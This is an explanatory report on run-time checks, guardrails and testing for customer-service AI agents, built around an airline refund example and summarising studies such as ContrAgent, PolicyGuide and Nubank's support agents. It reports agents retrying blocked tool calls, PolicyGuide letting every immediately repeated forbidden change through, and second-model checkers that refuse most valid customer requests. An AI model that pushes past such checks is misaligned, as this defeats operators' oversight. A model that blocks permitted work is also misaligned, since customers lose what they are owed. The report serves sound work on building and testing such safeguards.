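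When the software blocked a call and reported only that it had not run, agents often tried the same call again. Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions. Naming the broken rule and adding a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm, cut this to 144 attempts at 104 actions. Across the five models, the share of blocked actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents succeeded in 72.7% of tasks without the check, 68.9% with the check but no explanations, and 70.9% with explanations. Explaining the blocks seems to have recovered about half the loss, though the gain in task success could be due to chance.

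Some agents will never fix the call, so the operator needs to limit retries. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that passes a call, blocks it or returns a correction, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. After a set number of failed retries, the software blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and sends them the whole conversation and all the corrections. Three simple checks built this way rescued 19.9% of failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Naik and colleagues work at Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and they present the checks as a proof of concept.

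Large suppliers now sell similar checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a version from Amazon's cloud-computing business that runs outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change a rule without changing the agent. In one AWS example, the operator writes that a "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500, and software translates the sentence into code. Rules can also depend on earlier steps, as in another AWS example where the software denies a transfer of funds unless the agent has already looked up the balance of the same account.

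Someone still has to read the translated rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that if a written rule omits a condition the operator intended, enforcing the rule at run time can't restore that condition.

### Testing the conversation against a protocol

Checking a rule about the order of steps requires knowing what has happened in the conversation so far. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) does this for intent-based chatbots using runtime verification, a way of monitoring software as it runs. The chatbot sends a monitor an event whenever it recognises a user intent or proposes an action. After each event, the monitor checks the sequence so far against a formal protocol and returns true, false or inconclusive. If the verdict is false, the chatbot tells the user what went wrong and waits for new input. Otherwise, the conversation continues.

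Their demonstration chatbot places robots and other objects on a simulated factory floor. A request to put a robot at position (3, 5) is safe only if nothing is there already, which depends on earlier requests. The protocol therefore records the coordinates of each object and rejects a later request for the same position.

The airline could express its fourth rule, confirmation before payment, in the same way. In a simplified version of the researchers' notation, the protocol is:

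```
Refunds = { let booking, amount;
    not_payment*
    ask_confirmation(booking, amount)
    customer_agrees
    pay_refund(booking, amount)
    Refunds }
```

The asterisk means any number of events, including none. "Let" introduces two values that must stay the same until the payment. The last line starts the protocol again for any further refund. A payment is valid only if it comes immediately after the customer agrees to that amount for that booking.

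Suppose the customer with the cancelled Lisbon flight answers the request for confirmation with a question:

| Event sent to the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Customer asks for a refund | Inconclusive |
| Chatbot proposes to look up the Lisbon booking | Inconclusive |
| Chatbot proposes to ask for confirmation of $240 | Inconclusive |
| Customer asks how long refunds take | Inconclusive |
| Chatbot proposes to answer the question | Inconclusive |
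| Chatbot proposes to pay $240 for the Lisbon booking | False |

The protocol rejects the payment because the customer never agreed. A check of the payment alone would allow it, because the booking is eligible and the amount is right.

The monitor relies on the classifier's labels, so if the classifier mislabels a correction as agreement, the monitor would allow the Lisbon payment. One of the researchers' protocols requires a classifier confidence above 60%, which helps only when the confidence in a wrong label is at or below that threshold.

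Gatti and colleagues built two versions of the monitor, which act at different times. The version for Dialogflow, Google's chatbot platform, checks an action before it runs. The version for Rasa adds a monitoring policy beside the policies that choose each action, and can stop the chatbot only after the wrong action has run. Gatti and colleagues accepted this limitation because developers need to add only one file and three lines of configuration. A user can undo a mistake on a simulated factory floor, but the airline would have to recover $240 from a customer. The monitor added negligible delay in a 12-message test conversation. They did not test it on chatbots built on language models.

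### Blocking forbidden actions but not permitted ones

A check can prevent every violation by refusing everything, so its value depends on how much permitted work it lets through. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, measured both effects. Their system, ContrAgent, checks a language-model agent's tool calls against contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as an approval service that returns valid answers, with a guarantee about what the agent does. One guarantee requires a policy check before any refund:

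(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The symbols ¬, U, ∨ and G mean "not", "until", "or" and "always", so the agent either pays no refund until it has checked the policy or never pays one. Software tracks each formula during the conversation and tests every proposed call against it. In another example, the contract requires approval and caps refunds at $42. The agent has approval but proposes $50, so the software rejects the call before any money moves. Each contract also specifies whether to block the call, redirect the agent to a safe alternative or refer the case to a person.

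Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on SOPBench, which covers written procedures in seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a university. (Schabert and Peters used a different benchmark, SOP-Bench.) The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. Success is the share of permitted tasks in which the agent achieves the customer's goal. Safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action doesn't go through. An agent that refused every request would score 0% for success and 100% for safety.

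| Gemini 2.5 Flash with | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| The procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model was as safe as the contracts, but it blocked so many permitted actions that three quarters of customers with a valid request didn't get what they asked for. At the airline, passengers owed a refund would either give up or take up human staff's time.

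The differences grew with the number of constraints in the procedure. Each cell below gives success, then safety.

| Constraints | Procedure in the prompt | Second model | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 87%, 100% | 68%, 100% | 78%, 100% |
| 3–4 | 62%, 98% | 26%, 98% | 77%, 100% |
| 5–6 | 73%, 83% | 12%, 100% | 86%, 100% |
| 7–9 | 48%, 90% | 12%, 100% | 83%, 92% |
| 10 or more | 18%, 84% | 6%, 96% | 100%, 100% |

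With one or two constraints, prompting was as safe as using contracts and completed more permitted tasks, so an operator with a very short procedure may not need contracts. As procedures grew longer, the prompted model refused more and more customers it should have helped, while success under the contracts stayed at or above 77% and safety at or above 92%.

The contracts also kept safety at 98% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 45% with only a prompt. However, success with the contracts dropped from 90% to 68%, since a weak model still has to find the right step after a check blocks a wrong one.

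These results come from procedures that the benchmark's designers had already written as explicit constraints and thresholds. Most operators start with something vaguer, like the debt-collection procedure, and software couldn't check most of that procedure. When Xiao and colleagues ran their contracts over 5,435 recorded conversations that contained violations, the contracts detected about 75% of them. The researchers attributed the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover, so operators may not get 98% safety elsewhere. Xiao and Liu also work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software that ContrAgent grew out of.

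Sankar and colleagues report a more extreme case of overblocking. In tests where attackers tried to manipulate agents, the researchers let the agents read records but not change any. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### Duties that fall after the action

Some requirements apply only once an action is complete. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the requirements in the τ²-bench policies by what is needed to check them.

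| Kind of requirement | Example | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-level: the tool call's inputs are enough | Add no more than 2 GB of data to a plan | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Process-level: depends on the conversation or an earlier lookup | Cancel an order only if its status is "pending" | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Workflow-level: a step must follow the outcome of another step | Make sure a bill is paid before telling the customer so | 2 | 1 | 27 |

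Workflow-level requirements make up more than half of the telephone company's policy and hardly appear in the other two policies. In the company's procedure for overdue bills, the agent sends a payment request and the customer accepts it. After the payment, the agent must look up the bill and confirm that its status is "paid" before telling the customer.

Many run-time checks are triggered only when an agent proposes to change an account. Such a check can test whether everything required before the change was done, but it can't enforce a step required afterward, such as looking up the bill. If the agent skips the lookup and tells the customer that the bill is paid, it proposes no further change, so the check doesn't run. A later check could find the omission in the log, but the customer would already have the message. In some troubleshooting tasks, only the customer changes anything, so a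 check on account changes never runs. Kang and colleagues prove more generally that even a check that never makes a mistake can keep an agent on procedure only if it runs before every step at which the agent could first go wrong.

Their system, PolicyGuide, uses a language model to turn the company policy into a graph of steps before the chatbot goes into service. During a conversation, another model runs each time the customer writes. It lists the customer's open requests, finds the first unfinished step for each, and sends the chatbot instructions for the next step. Ordinary code stores the conversation's position in the graph. The table gives pass^4 for GPT-5.4 and includes PolicyGuard, the team's earlier system, which checks only account changes.

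| | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide averaged 62%, compared with 42% for the unchecked agent. Nearly all of its advantage over PolicyGuard came from the telephone company setting, and the differences in the other two settings could be due to chance. The graph accounted for much of the gain. On 40 telephone tasks, pass^4 was 67.5% with the graph and 35.0% when the guiding model had only the policy's text.

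The agent still took steps out of order. Kang and colleagues examined 160 telephone conversations for each system. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% reached the right result by a valid procedure, compared with 17.5% for the unchecked agent and 13.1% with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide runs when the customer writes, so after a payment the agent can still announce it before looking up the bill.

PolicyGuide is also easy to override. It intercepts the first unauthorised account change after each customer message, then lets the agent try again. When the researchers forced agents to repeat a forbidden change immediately, every repeat went through. An airline that used it would still need a strict check on the refund tool. The guidance cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and made conversations more than five times as long.

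For later duties, a ContrAgent contract can require a particular call as the agent's next action and reject anything else. If a duty has no deadline, the software can't count it as broken during the conversation, because the agent might still carry it out, so it reminds the agent at the end. For something as simple as looking up a bill, the operator could avoid the problem by having the payment software do it and return the result.

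### Filtering what the chatbot tells the customer

Checks on tool calls do little to prevent harmful or false statements. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attackers trying to make customer-service and travel agents write something harmful succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the check and 30.2% with it.

*NeMo Guardrails* describes an early design for filtering a chatbot's input and output. An input filter checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the customer. If either filter flags the text, a developer-written flow can replace the reply with a standard message. The filters are mostly prompts to a language model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two filters together blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and only 2% of harmless ones.

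Checking facts was harder. A language model that had to decide whether a passage from a document supported a draft reply was right about 80% of the time on an equal mix of supported and unsupported replies. The airline could use such a filter to catch the invented rule about tickets cancelled two days before departure. But if 20 of every 1,000 replies misstate the policy, and the filter is right 80% of the time on both good and bad replies, it would stop 16 wrong replies and 196 correct ones. At 99% accuracy, it would stop nearly all the wrong replies and about 10 correct ones. Newer models are probably well above 80%, but the airline would have to measure this on its own conversations.

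Current systems use much the same arrangement. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares four designs and settles on a single language model to classify both messages and replies. The operator lists what replies may and may not do. For example, they may not claim abilities the agent doesn't have. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that combines a general filter for harmful content with custom filters. Its input filters block requests for unauthorised products, questions about internal processes and any message not in English, even one from a genuine customer.

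A reply is harder to check than a tool call because it has no fixed fields. Software can compare the amount in a refund call with the limit, but a reply such as "you'll have the money by Friday" promises a refund without using the word, and whether the promise is wrong depends on the booking. *BARRED* (2026) tests filters on two rules of differing difficulty. One forbids disclosing employees' GPS coordinates, which software can often find by searching for a pattern. The other requires a set response when a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times, so the filter has to judge whether differently worded messages mean the same thing.

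Language models vary in how accurately they make these judgements. According to *LPG* (2026), reordering the list of rules changed the accuracy of fast filters by up to 7.4 percentage points. General safety filters also perform poorly on company rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested them on written records of agents' actions. Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta, was right in 43% of cases, compared with 90% for a small model trained for the task. Most of the trained model's errors were missed violations.

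Developers can also translate the reply into formal logic and have a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compare it with the policy. The solver is exact, but a language model has to do the translation, so *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) treats that step as the central problem. If the model translated "within 24 hours of booking" as "within 24 hours of departure", the solver would check the wrong claim. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write the checks as code in advance, partly because it is hard to judge an unfinished conversation against prose rules, even clear-cut ones. For its riskiest statements, such as who qualifies for a refund, the airline could have code insert approved wording and use the filter for the rest.

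### Handing over to a person

A blocked reply can sometimes be fixed without human review. *SafeGPT* (2026) first rephrases the reply or generates a new one under tighter instructions, and sends it to a human reviewer only if that fails. In other cases the chatbot should hand the conversation to a person without trying again. The agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* directs customers who show signs of vulnerability to a specialist team by telephone. The law may also require a hand-off, as it soon will for large companies in California.

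PolicyGuide failed to reach the right result in 18 of the 160 telephone conversations, and all 18 failures involved a transfer to staff. In ten, the guiding model ordered a transfer although the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent stated that a transfer was needed but never called the transfer tool, so a real customer would have been left waiting. The operator can prevent the second kind of failure by having code make the transfer as soon as a check shows that one is needed. Unnecessary transfers are harder to prevent, and they use up staff time the chatbot was meant to save.

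## Testing a chatbot against its requirements

Public benchmarks test models on other companies' policies, so an operator also has to test its chatbot on its own rules, before release and after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model. In Anthropic's terminology, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a grader is the logic that scores some part of the attempt.

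### Turning one rule into cases

A tester first has to know what the chatbot should do at each point. *DialFork* (2026) describes this intended procedure in four parts: the states a conversation can be in, the actions the chatbot can take, a function that gives the next state for each state and user input, and the objective. Most chatbots' instructions leave much of this implicit, so the tester has to infer it from the company policy.

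The airline's rewritten refund rule is precise enough to turn into cases. The most useful ones are at its limits and exceptions.

| Booking record | What the customer does | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled | Agrees to the amount | Refund |
| The customer cancelled exactly 24 hours after booking | Agrees to the amount | Refund |
| The customer cancelled 24 hours and one minute after booking | Insists that the airline cancelled | No refund |
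| The airline moved the flight by nine hours and nobody cancelled | Asks for a refund | Transfer to staff |
| The airline cancelled | Asks how long refunds take, then leaves | No refund |
| The booking tool fails | Asks for a refund | The rule doesn't say |

The last row shows a gap in the policy, which the airline should fill before it tests the chatbot on that case. For the other rows, one grader can compare the final database with the correct one. Another can check in the log that identity verification, the lookup, the customer's agreement and the payment came in that order.

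*Comparing Generative Chatbots Based on Process Requirements* (Lins, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) took its test questions from a diagram of a process in which a traveller books a flight, then a hotel, then an optional transfer, and finally a tour. The researchers gave the diagram's file to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and checked 13 requirements, such as whether each chatbot offered only the tasks available at that moment.

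The PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 chatbots both refused to end the process early, but allowed tasks out of order. PaLM 2 let the user book a transfer before the hotel. GPT-3.5 refused that request, but when the user asked for the tour instead, it treated the hotel as already booked and agreed. A tester who stopped after the first refusal would have missed this failure. The paper describes it as a failure in the text but lists it as a success in the tables, so GPT-3.5 met 85% of the requirements, not the reported 92%. Both models are now obsolete, but the method still works for any procedure with a diagram.

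### Checking a flow before it runs

When a chatbot's procedure is a flow in code, software can search its paths without holding a conversation. In *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023) did this with a model checker, a program that exhaustively tests a model of a system. According to Gatti and colleagues, Silva's team demonstrated the method on a real tourism chatbot.

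General-purpose model checkers require developers to describe the flow again in a special language. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by extracting the graph of steps automatically from four common agent toolkits. To check whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without human approval, it removes every approval step from the graph and looks for a path from the start to the tool. If it finds one, the agent can bypass approval. The airline could test its refund tool the same way by removing the confirmation step.

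Other checks detect dead ends. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A run-time check would miss this until an ordinary email arrived. The researchers found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. They had built the workflows themselves to test the software, so these figures don't show how common such defects are in practice. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) also uses known errors, testing twelve structural rules on 48 workflows made by altering three valid ones.

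These checks take less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps, so an operator can run them after every edit. They can't show whether the model will misread a customer or invent a policy. There is also little for them to check in an agent that is allowed to call any tool at any time.

### Varying the customers

A chatbot that handles a refund request correctly for one customer may fail when another makes spelling mistakes or gives the facts late. Testing every combination of such differences quickly takes a lot of work. If the airline varies four features of a conversation and gives each three values, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different features.

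*High-quality Conversational Systems* (Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues, 2022) recommends this method for chatbots, citing research on ordinary software in which testing all pairs typically found 47% to 97% of bugs. Learned models may be less predictable, so the airline should also test some longer combinations, such as an insistent customer who corrects the booking reference after hearing the amount.

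The IBM researchers tested intent classifiers with generated messages. A banking classifier was right on 85% of messages overall and 78% of those with several spelling mistakes. For a COVID-19 chatbot, accuracy was 91% on the quarter of messages that were easiest to tell apart and 63% on the hardest quarter. Some errors arose because the banking data had separate labels for "card not working" and "declined card payment", although customers described the two problems in much the same way.

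Ackerman and colleagues also want testing to improve business measures, including the share of calls completed without staff, staff time saved and customer satisfaction. But they evaluated only the part of their method used before release, so they didn't show that better test results improved any of these measures.

### Generating tests from the company policy

Writing hundreds of test cases by hand is slow, so several research teams have had language models write them. *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents* (2024) describes a method that turns a support procedure into a graph of the agent's steps, then turns that into a graph of messages and tool calls, which is closer to a conversation.

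*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) builds test cases from the whole company policy. A language model lists the rules, rates the difficulty of each, and scores how likely each pair is to come up together. The software picks a rule at random and moves from rule to rule, favouring likely pairs, until it reaches a chosen level of difficulty. A model then writes a customer request that involves those rules and creates matching database records. In one case, a customer changing an address asks partway through about a spouse's order, which the chatbot must not discuss.

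Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 test cases for each of τ-bench's airline and shop settings, which originally had 50 and 115. Six models' success rates on the new tests correlated with their success rates on the original ones, at 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the shop. The new tests also covered rules about getting the customer's consent, which τ-bench's scoring doesn't assess, and all the models had trouble with those rules.

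These correlations show that the generated tests rank models in much the same way as the originals, but not that each test has the right answer, which matters more to an operator looking for faults in one chatbot. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) examined this in 975 tests generated with IntellAgent, using five models of varying ability. Judge models generally gave higher scores to tests written by stronger models. The judges' scores also correlated with those of a person who rated 50 tests, though only moderately in some cases (0.32 to 0.67).

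Koren and colleagues found five recurring faults in the expected chatbot behaviour in low-scoring airline tests: invented steps, missing requests for information, missing confirmations, wrong handling of compensation, and forbidden actions. In one test, a customer wants to cancel a booking and asks about the refund, but the expected behaviour is for the chatbot to begin by helping to modify the booking and asking for a payment method. A chatbot that followed the policy would fail this test. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to review the expected behaviour before the operator relies on a generated test.

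Handwritten tests can leave some rules untested. The researchers found that 31% or 46% of the rules in τ³-bench's airline policy, depending on the judge, had at least three tasks in which the customer's actions conflicted with the rule. Three is a demanding threshold for a set of only 50 tasks. An operator can count tests for each rule in the same way to find rules that no test challenges.

### How many clean runs are enough

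Because results vary between runs, the airline has to repeat its tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot has no failures in 300 test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, which is 3 divided by the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers the same rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment is safe.

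| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A small test can be misleading because a chatbot that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of getting through 50 runs without a failure. In a test of 300 runs, a single failure raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

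The runs also have to be independent and relevant. If the airline runs 30 cases ten times each, and the chatbot tends to get a given case either always right or always wrong, the evidence is closer to 30 independent runs than 300. Conversations about baggage don't count towards a claim about refunds. The bound applies only to customers like those in the test, and the airline needs new runs to make the same claim after it changes the chatbot.

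### What each grader catches

Three hundred runs with no recorded failures mean little if the grader misses failures. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared graders on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and shop settings, using two older OpenAI models as agents. Running and grading the conversations cost about $88, or 4 cents each, so 300 runs with similar models would cost around $12.

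One grader was the benchmark's own scoring against its answer key. Another was a language model that read the conversation and tool calls. The third was a simple program that compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

The model judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand. The agent had made the wrong decision about changing data in 53 of them, and 11 of those involved a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. The table compares the graders with these labels.

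| Grader | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 1 | 6–9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 0 | 6–9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Commitment check | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

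The weak judge passed almost everything. Once it had the policy, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change, but it also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. A developer relying on it would waste a lot of time looking for faults that didn't exist.

The commitment check was certain to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im defined them as changes the task didn't call for, which is what the program looks for. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. At the airline, the check would catch a refund to an ineligible customer but not a refund of $420 when $240 was due.

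Im suggests also using the check after release, by specifying for each type of request whether the agent should change anything. That isn't enough for refunds, because whether a payment is due depends on the booking, so the airline's software would have to apply the eligibility rule to each one.

No grader judged policy compliance better than a rule that always answered "compliant". The two people also found it difficult, agreeing on only 74% of conversations even after meeting to clarify the criteria. An operator should therefore use code to grade payments and the order of steps, and have people check a sample of a model judge's verdicts on what the chatbot said.

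### Tracing a failure to its cause

If the chatbot refunds a customer who cancelled 25 hours after booking, the tester can trace the error back from the payment. The fault is in the tool if it returned the wrong cancellation time or none at all. If the time was correct but the policy didn't state the limit, the airline has to add it. If the time was correct and the policy stated the limit, the tester can try a different prompt, but blocking the payment in code is more reliable. Changing one thing at a time and rerunning the case shows which change worked.

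Software meant to prevent failures is sometimes at fault. Im also tested agents with a second model that reviewed each proposed change to the database. In the strictest version, the software blocked a change if the reviewer kept rejecting it, but this didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one shop conversation, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change five times because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The software had shown it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status was at character 950. The model judge passed the conversation, which had ended politely. Im didn't measure how much this fault affected the overall result.

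### From tests to live customers

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, tests and releases support agents. Nubank's developers turned the standard operating procedures for human staff into "routines", ordered steps the model can follow. In the routine for a missing card, the agent looks up the delivery, asks questions suited to the type of address, and offers a replacement if the problem remains. When a task always needs several lookups in a fixed order, the developers combine them into one tool in code.

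The developers keep separate versions of the instructions, routines, reply templates and tool descriptions. When a test fails, they trace the failure to one component and change only that. Gupta and colleagues say a change to one step doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Skipping the full retest seems risky because a new rule can conflict with an old one, so an operator with the resources should rerun every case.

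Three analysts labelled conversations, and software used their labels and explanations to improve the prompts of the card agent's model judges. The judges' accuracy, measured against the analysts' labels, rose from between 58% and 78% to between 73% and 89% across four kinds of judgement.

Nubank first released each new version to between 1% and 5% of customers. Across about ten versions of the card agent, those that failed fewer tests generally got better satisfaction scores. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by as much as 37 points. A version that barely improved in tests produced almost no gain in satisfaction.

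This is good evidence that Nubank's tests measured something customers cared about. However, the team dropped versions that tested poorly, so the comparison may leave out some that customers would have liked. The original version could only search help articles and transfer customers, while later ones gained tools for tracking and replacing cards. Those tools could have improved both the test results and satisfaction. Satisfaction also doesn't show that the chatbot followed procedure, since a customer may be happy to get an improper refund.

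Nubank reports live results for five agents, in percentage points:

| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with expert staff | Change in self-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

Satisfaction here measures how likely customers say they are to recommend the service, and self-service is the share of requests resolved without staff. The comparison with staff probably makes the agents look better than they are, because they can pass difficult cases to people. Self-service fell slightly for product explanations because requests to the language model failed, a fault that a test of the agent's replies could easily miss.

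Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 caused a different problem. GPT-4.1 had looked up a customer's details before answering without being told to, but GPT-5 often skipped this step. Adding an instruction to use the tools first fixed this. The GPT-5 version then did better than the GPT-4.1 version with customers and on every test except conciseness. Nubank now runs its full set of tests before changing models.

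Customers' requests can also change even if the chatbot stays the same. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 chatbot whose users asked first about quarantine and later about vaccines. They recommend statistical alerts for new topics and for changes in measures such as the share of calls completed without staff. If the airline began to reschedule flights more often, an alert could prompt it to add requests about rescheduled flights to its tests before the old results became misleading.
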